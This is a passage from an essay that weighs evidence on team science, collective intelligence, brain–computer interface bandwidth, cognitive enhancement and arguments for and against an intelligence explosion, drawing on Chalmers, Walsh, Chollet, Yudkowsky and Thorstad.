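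Excluding self-citations reduces the advantage of teams by only about 5 to 10%. But teams have no advantage in citations per author, because their papers average at least 3.5 authors and get only 2.1 times as many citations as solo papers. That comparison is a little unfair to teams, since each member may have spent less time on the paper than a solo author would.

Citation counts also can't distinguish a new idea from a useful refinement of an old one. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) therefore uses the CD index to measure the disruptiveness of more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely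 to write one of the most disruptive 5%.

People who work alone may choose different topics, so Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject matter. Nearly two thirds of the difference remained. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes, including those of small teams. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) compares this to large companies buying start-ups and developing their ideas.

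Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, think the apparent decline in disruption with team size is mostly an artefact. Large teams cite more references, and each extra reference is another earlier work that later papers may also cite, which lowers the disruption index. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similarly long lists, disruption rose with team size. Their new index, which scores a paper against each reference separately and averages the results, also favoured large teams in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. They add that Nobel Prize-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same decades.

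*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) defends the original study, which Lingfei Wu also worked on, and shows that the new index has a bias of its own. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has only 100. At most 100 later papers can cite both, so at least 900 cite the paper without that reference. The score for the pair is therefore at least (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. A highly cited paper with many rarely cited references will score as disruptive even if it mainly extends one well-known discovery.

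One such paper reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms near absolute zero, in sodium atoms soon after another team had made one from rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 count as developing existing work under the original index, and 106 of those count as disruptive under the new one.

Each side has good arguments against the other's index. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references, and found that teams were more likely than solo authors to write papers in the 5% that most strongly develop earlier work. But that doesn't show that teams write fewer disruptive papers, because they could write more than their share of both kinds. The size of Nobel-winning teams doesn't settle the question either, since the prize rewards both kinds of work. Small teams may have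 more of the new ideas, but the evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2017.

### Are some groups cleverer than others?

Psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of groups. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the differences in their scores. The average intelligence of a group's members and the intelligence of its smartest member each predicted this factor only weakly. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and if no one dominated the conversation.

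Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. They argued that a similar pattern could appear if some groups made little effort on any of the tasks. In 2021 Woolley and others pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found the factor. How members worked together predicted a group's score on it better than their individual skills did. Woolley also worked on the study that first reported the factor, so the 2021 analysis isn't an independent check on that study.

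Even if the factor is real, it shows only that some small groups work better than others. A group could score high and still do worse than its smartest member would have done alone.

### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that individual brilliance explains much less about invention than people suppose. They think societies produce inventions much as networks of neurons produce thoughts, and that no single inventor is more essential than a single neuron. New ideas come from lucky accidents, combinations of old ideas and small improvements. How often they come depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn from one another and how much their ideas differ. Tasmania's loss of bone tools fits this account.

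A larger group helps most when its members combine ideas. If fifty people have one idea each, they can try 1,225 pairs, and would need a conversation to discuss each one. Muthukrishna put the theory more bluntly in an LSE press release, *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), saying that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

No one has to understand why an invention works, either. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, people at best partly understand most of the things they use, but experiments show that a group can keep improving a solution by copying whatever works best. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* discusses knowledge that belongs to a group as a whole but to none of its members. So groups exceed individual minds in at least one sense, because they can make and maintain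 things that no member could fully explain.

The comparison with neurons has limits, though. A neuron receives signals from thousands of others at once, while a person can follow only one conversation at a time. Individual ability also matters in the theory itself. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's computer simulation, culture was more likely to start accumulating if the ancestors were already good at learning on their own, because only then did they know anything worth copying. Larger crowds are also not always wiser. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) gives much of the credit to political, legal and scientific institutions, which can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

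### More answers or better ideas?

A group can reach a result that no member could have reached alone, even though each step was within some member's ability. The inventors of the microprocessor did this, as did the contributors who settled the hardest question in the algebra project. They needed one another's knowledge and time, but none of them needed to have a thought beyond human ability.

If groups could have such thoughts, we might expect large teams to be especially good at connecting distant fields. Wu and colleagues found that surprising combinations of sources became more common as teams grew to between eight and ten members, but then became rarer, and eventually less common than in papers by solo authors. They suggest that authors are more likely to publish such a combination if a few of them know both fields than if the knowledge is spread across many people. The link with team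 size is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if someone has to hold two ideas in mind together to see the connection.

The algebra project also left open whether law 677 implies law 255 for operations on finite sets. Participants answered every other question about the finite case, apart from an equivalent mirror-image one. They suspect that law 677 does not imply law 255, but despite much effort, nearly all their techniques for finding a counterexample fail. More volunteers might help if one of them has the right idea. But the question may be just as hard for a much better mind, so the failure doesn't prove that human cognitive limits are the obstacle.

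There is good evidence that groups produce more than individuals, make fewer mistakes and draw on more knowledge, but much less evidence that they can have an insight too big for any one member. Dividing the work doesn't help with a problem whose thirty parts nobody can separate or simplify, and searching in parallel helps only if somebody has a chance of solving it alone. Similarly, if McGinn is right that people can't form the concept needed to explain consciousness, working in a group won't enable them to form it.

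### A Singularity made of people and machines

Some writers think groups could nevertheless become superhuman if computers connected them well enough. One of Vinge's four routes to the Singularity is a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, has long argued that the internet is joining people and machines into a "global brain". He thinks intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world, so he expects superhuman intelligence to come from this network rather than from an isolated machine that keeps improving itself.

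Michelucci makes a similar case for human computation, meaning systems in which people do some of the processing. He considers it a more promising near-term route to superior intelligence than AI, because experts disagree widely about when AI will surpass people and because he assumes that building such an AI requires a detailed model of how the brain works. In his scheme, machines calculate, store and count, while people contribute language, vision, abstraction and creativity. One of his examples is reCAPTCHA, which asked website visitors to type distorted words to prove they were human. Some of these were words from old newspapers that software had failed to read, so hundreds of millions of people unknowingly helped to digitise a century of The New York Times.

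That is an impressive amount of work, but nobody involved had to think of anything new. The division of labour has also changed since 2016. AI developers built today's language models without a detailed model of the brain, and these programs now handle many of the language and vision tasks that Michelucci assigned to people. Discover relied on a similar division for its own forecast of a "Cybernetic Singularity", in which people gradually merge with computers. It pointed out that a chess player with a computer could beat either a person or a computer alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, if anything.

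The number of people who can join a network is also limited. Suppose ten million of the world's eight billion people do research. If a perfect network brought in everyone else, there would be 800 times as many researchers. At the rate US research effort has been growing, that increase would take about 155 years, and then there would be nobody left to recruit. Progress might be very fast by then, but it could keep speeding up only if ideas kept making the next ones easier to find. Machines that could do research would remove this limit on numbers.

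## Could the limits be removed by changing the brain?

A society that has run out of new researchers could still try to make each researcher more capable. The best-known proposal is the brain–computer interface, a device that exchanges information between the brain and a computer by reading brain signals or stimulating the brain. Other proposals include changing the brain through drugs or genetics, or copying it into a computer.

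### Like talking to a tree

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), Musk argues for the brain implants his company Neuralink makes on the grounds that fingers convey information too slowly. If an AI can communicate at terabits per second and a person manages only bits, he said, "it's like talking to a tree". He thinks much of the brain's work is compressing concepts into a few syllables or keystrokes, and that a good deal is lost by the time the listener has turned these back into concepts. Musk expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years, which at one bit per character is two books every second.

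Musk expects AI to arrive even without better brains, and wants the link so that people can keep up with it. He doesn't claim that a Singularity has to wait for enhancement. The enhancement-first view does, so it depends on slow communication holding back progress itself.

One of Musk's figures suggests that slow communication isn't the main limit. He reckons that people communicate at less than one bit per second on average, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or parts of words) in a day. This counts each token as one bit. A word carries about five bits, but his estimate still holds for anyone who says fewer than 17,000 words a day. People can talk at 13 bits per second, so if they average less than one, they are not using speech more than nine tenths of the time. Sleeping and listening explain part of that, but a faster channel helps only when someone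 has more to say than they can get out.

His point about listening is better. He plays podcasts at one and a half times or twice the normal speed, so he can evidently take in speech faster than people normally talk. Twice the pace of a clear lecture is 320 words a minute, or 27 bits per second. That is about as fast as people read, so the spare capacity is a factor of two or three rather than a hundred thousand.

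### Is the bottleneck in the fingers?

Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, however good the brain implant, and that he could just as well use a telephone. They call the feeling of having far more to say than one can express "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and this feels like being able to have them all at once. A clear lecture conveys information only a third faster than expert typing, which suggests that the fingers are not the main obstacle.

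Most people aren't expert typists, so typing does slow them down. But if a researcher spends a fifth of the working day typing, an implant that made typing instantaneous would let them get only 1.25 times as much done. If every researcher gained as much, the United States would be about five years ahead of where it would otherwise be, based on the growth figures used earlier. Dictation software offers part of that gain without surgery.

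A faster link might also leave the quality of thought unchanged. mdserruya points out in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* that bonobos and people have similar eyes, ears and hands, and so roughly the same capacity for input and output. Their brains differ in internal structure, so a bonobo with a perfect implant would still think like a bonobo. The comparison shows that bandwidth isn't sufficient for human intelligence, but people might still gain from more of it.

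### From electrodes to intentions

The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang examines the bandwidth argument in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, which appeared in July 2026. He thinks it confuses three quantities:

1. Interface capacity is the amount of neural signal that a device can record or alter. It depends on the number of electrodes and their precision.
2. Decodable states are the different conditions of the brain that software can tell apart in that signal.
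3. Meaningful input and output is what a person can actually use, confirm and express.

An increase in the data an implant records needn't produce an equal increase in what its user communicates. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes, and Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. If each electrode picked up one neuron, the implant would record about 10,000 bits per second. With 100,000 electrodes, it would record about a megabit per second. Musk's forecast could therefore be correct about the device's data rate even if the user communicated no more information than before.

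Extra electrodes are still useful because the relevant signal is faint and scattered among others. Angle compares an implant to a speed camera, which has to take a sharp picture of the car even though the police need to send only the few characters on the number plate.

The step from the second quantity to the third is harder. An implant might detect a word that its user is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. Jiang argues that a decoded word becomes communication only when the user selects it and accepts it as their own. Software can reduce this work by predicting what the user wants to say, but somebody still has to check the prediction.

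Checking a decoder's output also limits how fast a user can communicate. Suppose the decoder instantly guesses each 15-word sentence, and the user reads it before approving it. At 250 words a minute, reading takes 3.6 seconds, so the user can approve at most 21 bits per second. The user could go faster by approving sentences unread, but then the software would be deciding part of what they say.

Jiang also suggests why intentions form slowly. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn. Practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism take care of the rest, so the brain never needed to make choices faster. He sees a hint of this in the brain's electrical rhythms, which have similar frequencies across mammals even though their brains differ several thousandfold in volume. This may be because all mammals' muscles work at similar speeds and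 the brain has to keep time with them. Intentions that formed thousands of times faster would need a brain with quite different timing. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody has measured the speed of thought from brain rhythms, and the argument doesn't rule out many slow streams of choices running in parallel.

Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a skill to the brain. A pianist's skill depends on hand size, control of particular muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Copying the activity of one pianist's brain into another person's wouldn't supply these, though stimulation might speed up practice. He leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts into the brain. This question matters more for science, because facts and concepts are most of what a newcomer has to learn.

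### Could there be a faster inner stream?

Researchers have measured human throughput only in people who were using their bodies. Even a memory champion takes in the cards through the eyes and reports their order by voice or hand. Jiang concedes that these measurements can't exclude a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, and that experiments would have to determine the size of any such stream.

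Zheng and Meister's prediction is untested. The leading speech implants can't test it because they read the commands the brain sends to the speech muscles, and those commands may be as slow as speech itself. A suitable experiment would give an implant user a task with known right answers and measure whether correct answers came out at, say, 100 bits per second. The prediction is still more likely to be right than wrong, since people who are only thinking, such as chess players considering a move, also seem to follow one line of thought at a time.

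Angle, whose implant company is Paradromics, doesn't dispute the prediction. He says such slow decisions seem to overturn the idea that implants will free a fast mind from a slow body. But he defends high data rates because experience matters as well as decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog, so each decision carries one bit. A blind and paralysed player could hear "cat", answer "left" and leave the throw to a robot, but would miss all the fun.

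That justifies building better implants for patients, but it doesn't give us reason to expect faster science. Paradromics also advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device. That figure comes from pre-clinical tests and describes how fast the device can transmit neural data, not how fast a person can communicate.

### What implants can do now

In 2021 an implant turned one paralysed person's attempted handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Two years later, some of the same researchers decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, and another team reached 78. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that about a quarter of the words were wrong in both speech studies and that the faster team used a small vocabulary.

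The main advance since then has been in reliability. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a man paralysed by ALS, which had also made his speech very hard to understand. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speech. Over nearly two years, he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job.

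At first he tried to speak aloud, then he switched to moving his face silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. Jiang expects this sort of gain when an implant reduces the effort of moving.

Another man, who can't move his fingers, types by trying to move them. *Learning-related population dynamics...* reports that he started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110. The decoder's design stayed the same, so much of the improvement probably came from practice.

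The table converts these speeds at one bit per character. For comparison, it includes the speeds of phone typing and conversation from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| Method | Speed per minute | Bits per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, everyday use | 56 words | 4.7 | 53% of sentences right at once |
| Same man, copying silently | 49.7 words | 4.1 | 96.5% of words |
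| Same man, copying aloud | 30.6 words | 2.6 | over 99% of words |
| Typing implant | 110 characters | 1.8 | – |
| Typing on a phone | 36 words | 3.0 | – |
| Conversation | 160 words | 13 | – |

The man with the speech implant corrected another 13% of his sentences himself and rated 26% as mostly right. His everyday speed and his 99% accuracy were measured under different conditions, so quoting them together would be wrong. Results also vary between patients. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports a 2026 trial with a person who had long been locked in (conscious but almost completely paralysed), in which 22% of words were wrong even with a fifty-word vocabulary.

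The man with the speech implant also moved a cursor, at 2.9 bits per second. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) repeats Neuralink's own 2024 figure of 8.0 and puts an ordinary mouse at about 10. These figures come from different tests and don't convert directly into bits of English.

None of these implants lets a person communicate faster than a healthy person can talk. Going from 4.7 bits per second to Musk's megabit per second would take a 200,000-fold increase. Speech implants also only send information out of the brain, so they don't help a scientist learn faster. Devices that send information into the brain are much less advanced. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on electrodes in the eye, every patient who received them remained legally blind.

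Headsets avoid surgery but are far slower than implants. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested 48 people without disabilities. They pointed at 0.35 to 0.43 bits per second with the headset, less than a tenth of their rate with the mouse. They were new to the headset, which relies mostly on signals from facial muscles and eye movements, so the result provides little evidence about implants or about how fast people think.

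### Genes, drugs and copied brains

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could in principle choose the embryo with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. If genetic differences alone would give siblings' IQ scores a standard deviation of 7.5 points, choosing the best of ten embryos with a perfect test would add 11 to 12 points on average, because the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a test that captured a tenth of the variation, the gain would be less than four points. Gene editing could in theory achieve more, but intelligence depends on a great many variants with tiny effects, and an editor would have to know which ones matter and change many of them safely.

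Even a gain of 11 or 12 points would leave nearly everyone within the present human range. But if a whole generation gained that much, nine or ten times as many people would score above 145. If research progress depended only on the number of such people, a tenfold increase would put a country about 54 years ahead, as calculated earlier, without changing the long-run rate of progress. Jones found that inventors first patent something at an average age of 29, which the first of these children would reach in the mid-2050s.

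Drugs could act sooner, but none is known to make a healthy, rested person think several times faster. Stimulants such as caffeine mainly help tired people stay alert. Even a drug that safely removed the need for sleep would only lengthen the waking day from 16 hours to 24. If people then worked 50% more, research would move forward about nine years, but testing and approving the drug might take longer than that.

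Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Storage probably isn't the obstacle, since the strengths of all the brain's connections would fit into about 50 terabytes. Computing power may not be the obstacle either. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain, which the largest computers now exceed.

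Scanning a human brain in enough detail to emulate it is much harder. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how each neuron behaves or changes as it learns, so nobody can reliably predict when a human brain will be emulated. An emulation running at the brain's normal speed would have the same limits as the original. Any gain would come from speeding it up or copying it, as with other digital minds.

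Hutter, a computer scientist, expects a singularity to come from software. He thinks physical and biological limits probably rule out one based on drugs or genetic engineering. He gives no detailed argument for this, but he defines a singularity as infinite change in finite time, and it is hard to see how a brain of fixed size could undergo that. He also thinks that a person joined to a computer by implants might become vastly more intelligent, but that only the computer's share would keep growing, until the biological brain was unnecessary.

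This argument is convincing about brains, but it doesn't refute Vinge's hope for intelligence amplification. Vinge's amplified researchers only have to build the first machine that can undergo an intelligence explosion, and a modest improvement in their own intelligence might be enough for that if it came in time.

### Thirty years for one generation

Musk would consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years at little risk. Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by late January 2026, according to the investment firm Social Capital. Another obstacle is that the signal can weaken over months or years as tissue reacts to the implant and electrodes fail, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026).

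AI is improving much faster. In 2012 Hutter described a common belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years. A child from an embryo chosen today would be about 5 to 15 years old by then. He also assumed that computing power doubles every year and a half, a millionfold increase over thirty years. At half that pace, the increase would still be a thousandfold. More computing power doesn't guarantee better minds, but AI has gone from labelling photographs to writing software since 2012, which is less time than it takes to raise a child.

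Implants also depend on progress in AI. Card and colleagues got their best accuracy from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and used a separate language model to choose the most likely words. So far implants have contributed much less to AI than they have gained from it. If AI research stalled for thirty years, a generation of children with better genes could grow up and help restart it.

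## Do the limits still matter if machines do the thinking?

If AI research doesn't stall, machines may be doing much of the thinking before anyone has a faster brain. Good's argument leaves out a step, but if he was right, human limits can delay a Singularity only by delaying the first ultraintelligent machine.

### Good's missing step

By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. That doesn't mean it can design a machine better than itself, which an intelligence explosion requires.

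In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step. If people designed the machine, it can't be better than the best machine people can design. Since it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. He then states the full argument using three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

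1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or ban keeps intelligent systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that people could copy the brain in software or deliberately produce intelligence, which evolution produced blindly. For the second, he argues that people will probably make AI by an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, since parents can't make their children more intelligent by getting better at conceiving them. Copying brains isn't either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program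 or a learning algorithm.

The third premise applies Good's reasoning repeatedly. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is over 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. This works only if a designer that is 10% more intelligent can again produce a 10% improvement. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If the gains were instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

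In this argument, people only have to build the first AI and perhaps improve it into AI+, though the AI could help with that. The proportionality thesis is about machines, and could be false even if human brains had no limits. Chalmers also allows that the first self-improving machine might be less intelligent than a person, as long as it was good at improving itself, which would make people's task easier.

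The objection from human limits is therefore that people may not be clever enough to start the process. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) complains that believers in a singularity assume people are clever enough, which is part of what they have to prove. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that it would lead to runaway growth in intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be a coincidence if the limit on what people can create lay exactly at their own level of intelligence. His argument is a reasonable case that building a smarter machine is plausible, but it doesn't explain how to do it.

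### Can people build a mind they don't understand?

A common reason for doubt is that designers must understand what they design, and the human brain may be too complicated for people to understand. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, points out in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018) that billions of people have lived and none has designed an intelligence. In the article, this raises the question of why anyone expects people to design a machine that can. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, Roman Yampolskiy adds that people carry their own "source code" in their DNA and still don't know how it makes them intelligent.

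Billions of people have lived without any of them building a smarter-than-human machine alone, but this does little to show that people can't build one together. Nobody has ever built an airliner alone from raw materials, yet airliners exist. Nearly all of those billions also lived before there were computers.

A better answer is that evolution produced human intelligence through random variation and selection, with no understanding involved, so understanding can't be necessary for producing intelligence. Chalmers infers that people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

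People who train neural networks work in a partly similar way. A neural network is a program with very many adjustable numbers. Its makers decide how the numbers combine, how to measure success, and how to change the numbers when the network does badly. Training then sets the numbers, and nobody chooses them individually or can explain what most of them do. The makers of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, gave it the rules but no human games. It played against itself and adjusted its numbers to favour moves that had led to wins. Within three days it played far better than any person, including its makers.

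So people can build things that outperform them and that they don't understand, but this leaves several points unproved. Evolution may have needed enormous luck as well as billions of years to produce intelligence. Our own existence doesn't show that it was easy, because intelligent beings always live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed almost everywhere else. Training also requires a way to measure success. A Go program can find out who won in a fraction of a second, but it may take decades to find out whether a scientific idea is any good.

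Making an intelligent machine is also different from making one that can improve intelligence. Walsh calls this one of his strongest arguments. His example is a network that learns to recognise speech but gets no better at designing learning algorithms. Yampolskiy replies that a machine superior to people at everything would also be superior at AI research. He accepts, though, that Walsh's argument is probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion, because nobody knows how far anything can improve intelligence. Walsh's example is now dated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that write and edit whole files on their own, and programming is a large part of AI research.

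### What a digital researcher wouldn't inherit

Human-level AI needn't have a person's body, career or memory. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer.

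A human-level machine could become superhuman in speed or numbers without any new discovery about intelligence. Suppose a program does research exactly as well as one person and at the same speed. It can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so it does the work of 4.4 people. If it ran a hundred times faster, it would do the work of 438 people. A thousand copies at that speed would do the work of 438,000, or about 4% of the ten million researchers assumed earlier in this report. This would require enough computers, and if one copy needed a whole data centre to think at human speed, a thousand copies would be a long way off.

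Copying also removes much of the burden of knowledge, because once a program has learned a subject, every later copy starts out knowing it. Yampolskiy lists further advantages, including exact memory, added hardware, freedom from sleep, direct sharing of complex ideas, and code that can be edited quickly. Programmers could change one copy, compare it with the original and keep whichever did better, an experiment that takes a generation with human genes.

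Walsh uses Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster to argue that speed doesn't bring intelligence, since the dog still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog might learn chess if somebody could train it for thousands of years, but admits that this is speculation. The example matters less here than either of them suggests, because a human-level machine would start with human abilities. People developed calculus and computers at ordinary human speed, so an equally capable mind running a hundred times faster should finish at least the thinking part of such work much sooner. Speed alone gives no reason to expect the machine to have ideas that no person could ever have, which would also require it to think better than people do.

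### Would anyone notice?

In theory, AIs that design faster computers could speed up their own work. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are AIs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if the laws of physics allowed it.

Hutter asks who would see this as an explosion of intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If new hardware speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing. They have the same conversations and make the same discoveries in each subjective year. They could detect the change only by observing the real world, which would appear to slow down and finally stop.

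At first, people outside the virtual world could record events in it and replay them slowly, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed data looks random. If the society used its new hardware to run more minds instead of faster ones, no individual would become more intelligent. Hutter concludes that speed could explode without anyone, inside or outside, witnessing an explosion in intelligence.

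The puzzle is a good reason not to treat speed and intelligence as the same thing. It is less of a problem for the Singularity, which requires only that unaided people can no longer follow what is happening, and the outsiders in Hutter's story clearly can't. Machines researching our world would also notice their own speed, because bacteria would grow and factories would make chips no faster than before. To a mind running a hundred times faster than ours, a one-month experiment would seem to last about eight years.

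### Would machines still need people?

Human limits could still matter after the first machine if machines always needed people. *Суперинтеллект и технологическая сингулярность*, the Russian paper that claims an absolute barrier, holds that machines always will need people, because a finite human observer must set each next goal. The paper is a preprint and appeared without peer review.

Two of the preprint's own concessions weaken that claim. It accepts that a person could give an AI one final goal, such as making people live as long as possible, and get significant results, and that an AI could replace a scientific model that had stopped predicting well. But "build a system that is better at AI research than you are" is also a single goal, and each machine could pass it on to the next. According to the preprint, the series would still end when progress required an entirely new framework.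 Even if this were true, machines might far surpass people before they needed one. The preprint also describes its claim as testable, since traces of a very advanced alien civilisation would refute it. A machine that repeatedly posed fruitful new questions without human guidance would also be good evidence against the claim, and would be easier to test for.

Chollet has a different reason for thinking that machines won't leave people behind. He argues that civilisation, rather than any individual brain, solves problems. A brilliant child growing up ten thousand years ago, with no writing, no science and a language of perhaps 5,000 words, would have achieved little by modern standards. People with very high IQs today don't solve all the great problems or take over the world, because their surroundings limit them too. Billions of people, with their books, computers and institutions, may eventually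 build a superhuman AI, but it will be only one more part of civilisation, no more able than one person to create a greater AI by itself. He adds that self-improving systems always run into bottlenecks, and that science has made roughly steady progress even as its resources have grown.

Others have made similar arguments. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response to a 2021 essay by the writer Ted Chiang, agrees with him that self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. *The Intelligence Explosion* describes the view of Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language, were social.

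Chollet's argument also undermines the argument from slow minds, because he says brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If he is right, slow brains aren't preventing a Singularity, and speeding them up wouldn't bring one about.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster. Experiments would hold them back, so he guesses that progress might be only fifty times as fast, but he can't believe that its pace wouldn't change. He also argues that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds, so we can't infer much about machines from the failure of geniuses to take over the world. Similarly, nobody could have concluded that humans wouldn't build rockets just because the cleverest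 chimpanzees don't.

Yudkowsky's most concrete reply is that AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the knowledge of Go that generations of players had built up, without using any of it. So a single system can sometimes get further than civilisation has. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that people don't combine their abilities very efficiently.

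These examples refute the general rule that no single system can outdo civilisation, but they don't show that one could do so in AI research. A Go program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself, while a biologist or chip designer has to wait for results from physical tests. Today's language models also learned from text that millions of people wrote, as Chollet would expect. But a machine that has learned from this text doesn't need people to write it again, so depending on civilisation in this way doesn't force it to continue at a human pace.

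### Limits that would hold for any mind

Most of Walsh's remaining objections would also apply to researchers who thought a thousand times faster than people and never forgot anything, so they are probably not about human limits.

Walsh points out that there are physical limits, such as the speed of light, and that complex systems often have their own. For instance, brain size limits how many relationships a primate can maintain, and the limit for people is between 100 and 250. Intelligence may have a ceiling too. Walsh sees no reason to think people are near it, but little reason to think it is far above them. Yampolskiy replies that any limits may be too far off to affect what people would experience as an explosion.

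Hutter gives two games as examples of a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than a player who never loses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take too much calculation, so programs can keep getting closer without reaching it. Whether this progress looks like an explosion depends on how play is scored. If perfect play scores 1, programs scoring 0.9 and 0.99 seem nearly equal. If the score is 1 divided by the distance from perfection, the same programs score 10 and 100, and the scale has no top. Hutter thinks the first scale is more natural for chess, but he doubts that people are near the ceiling in a world as rich as ours. Go is evidence for his view in one small area, since the best human players turned out to be far below what was possible.

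Some problems also get harder faster than any realistic computer improves. If each additional item doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Turing also proved that no machine can solve certain problems. Yampolskiy answers that a machine could still be vastly superior to people at the many other problems. Walsh himself notes that AI often finds adequate answers where perfect ones are out of reach. These limits rule out unlimited intelligence, which a Singularity doesn't require.

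### Fewer fish in the pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that they will then improve at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans, which he calls an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He cites one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

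His other objections are that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that energy and materials run short, and that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

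Thorstad argues that this difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with machines won't remove it. He makes one exception, for the burden of knowledge, because machines are good at storing large amounts of knowledge.

Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which is a good reason to doubt the proportionality thesis. Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing, whose work led to computers, with an average person who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy ideas were still available. He adds that Turing's skill at designing machines doesn't show that more intelligent people are always good at it.

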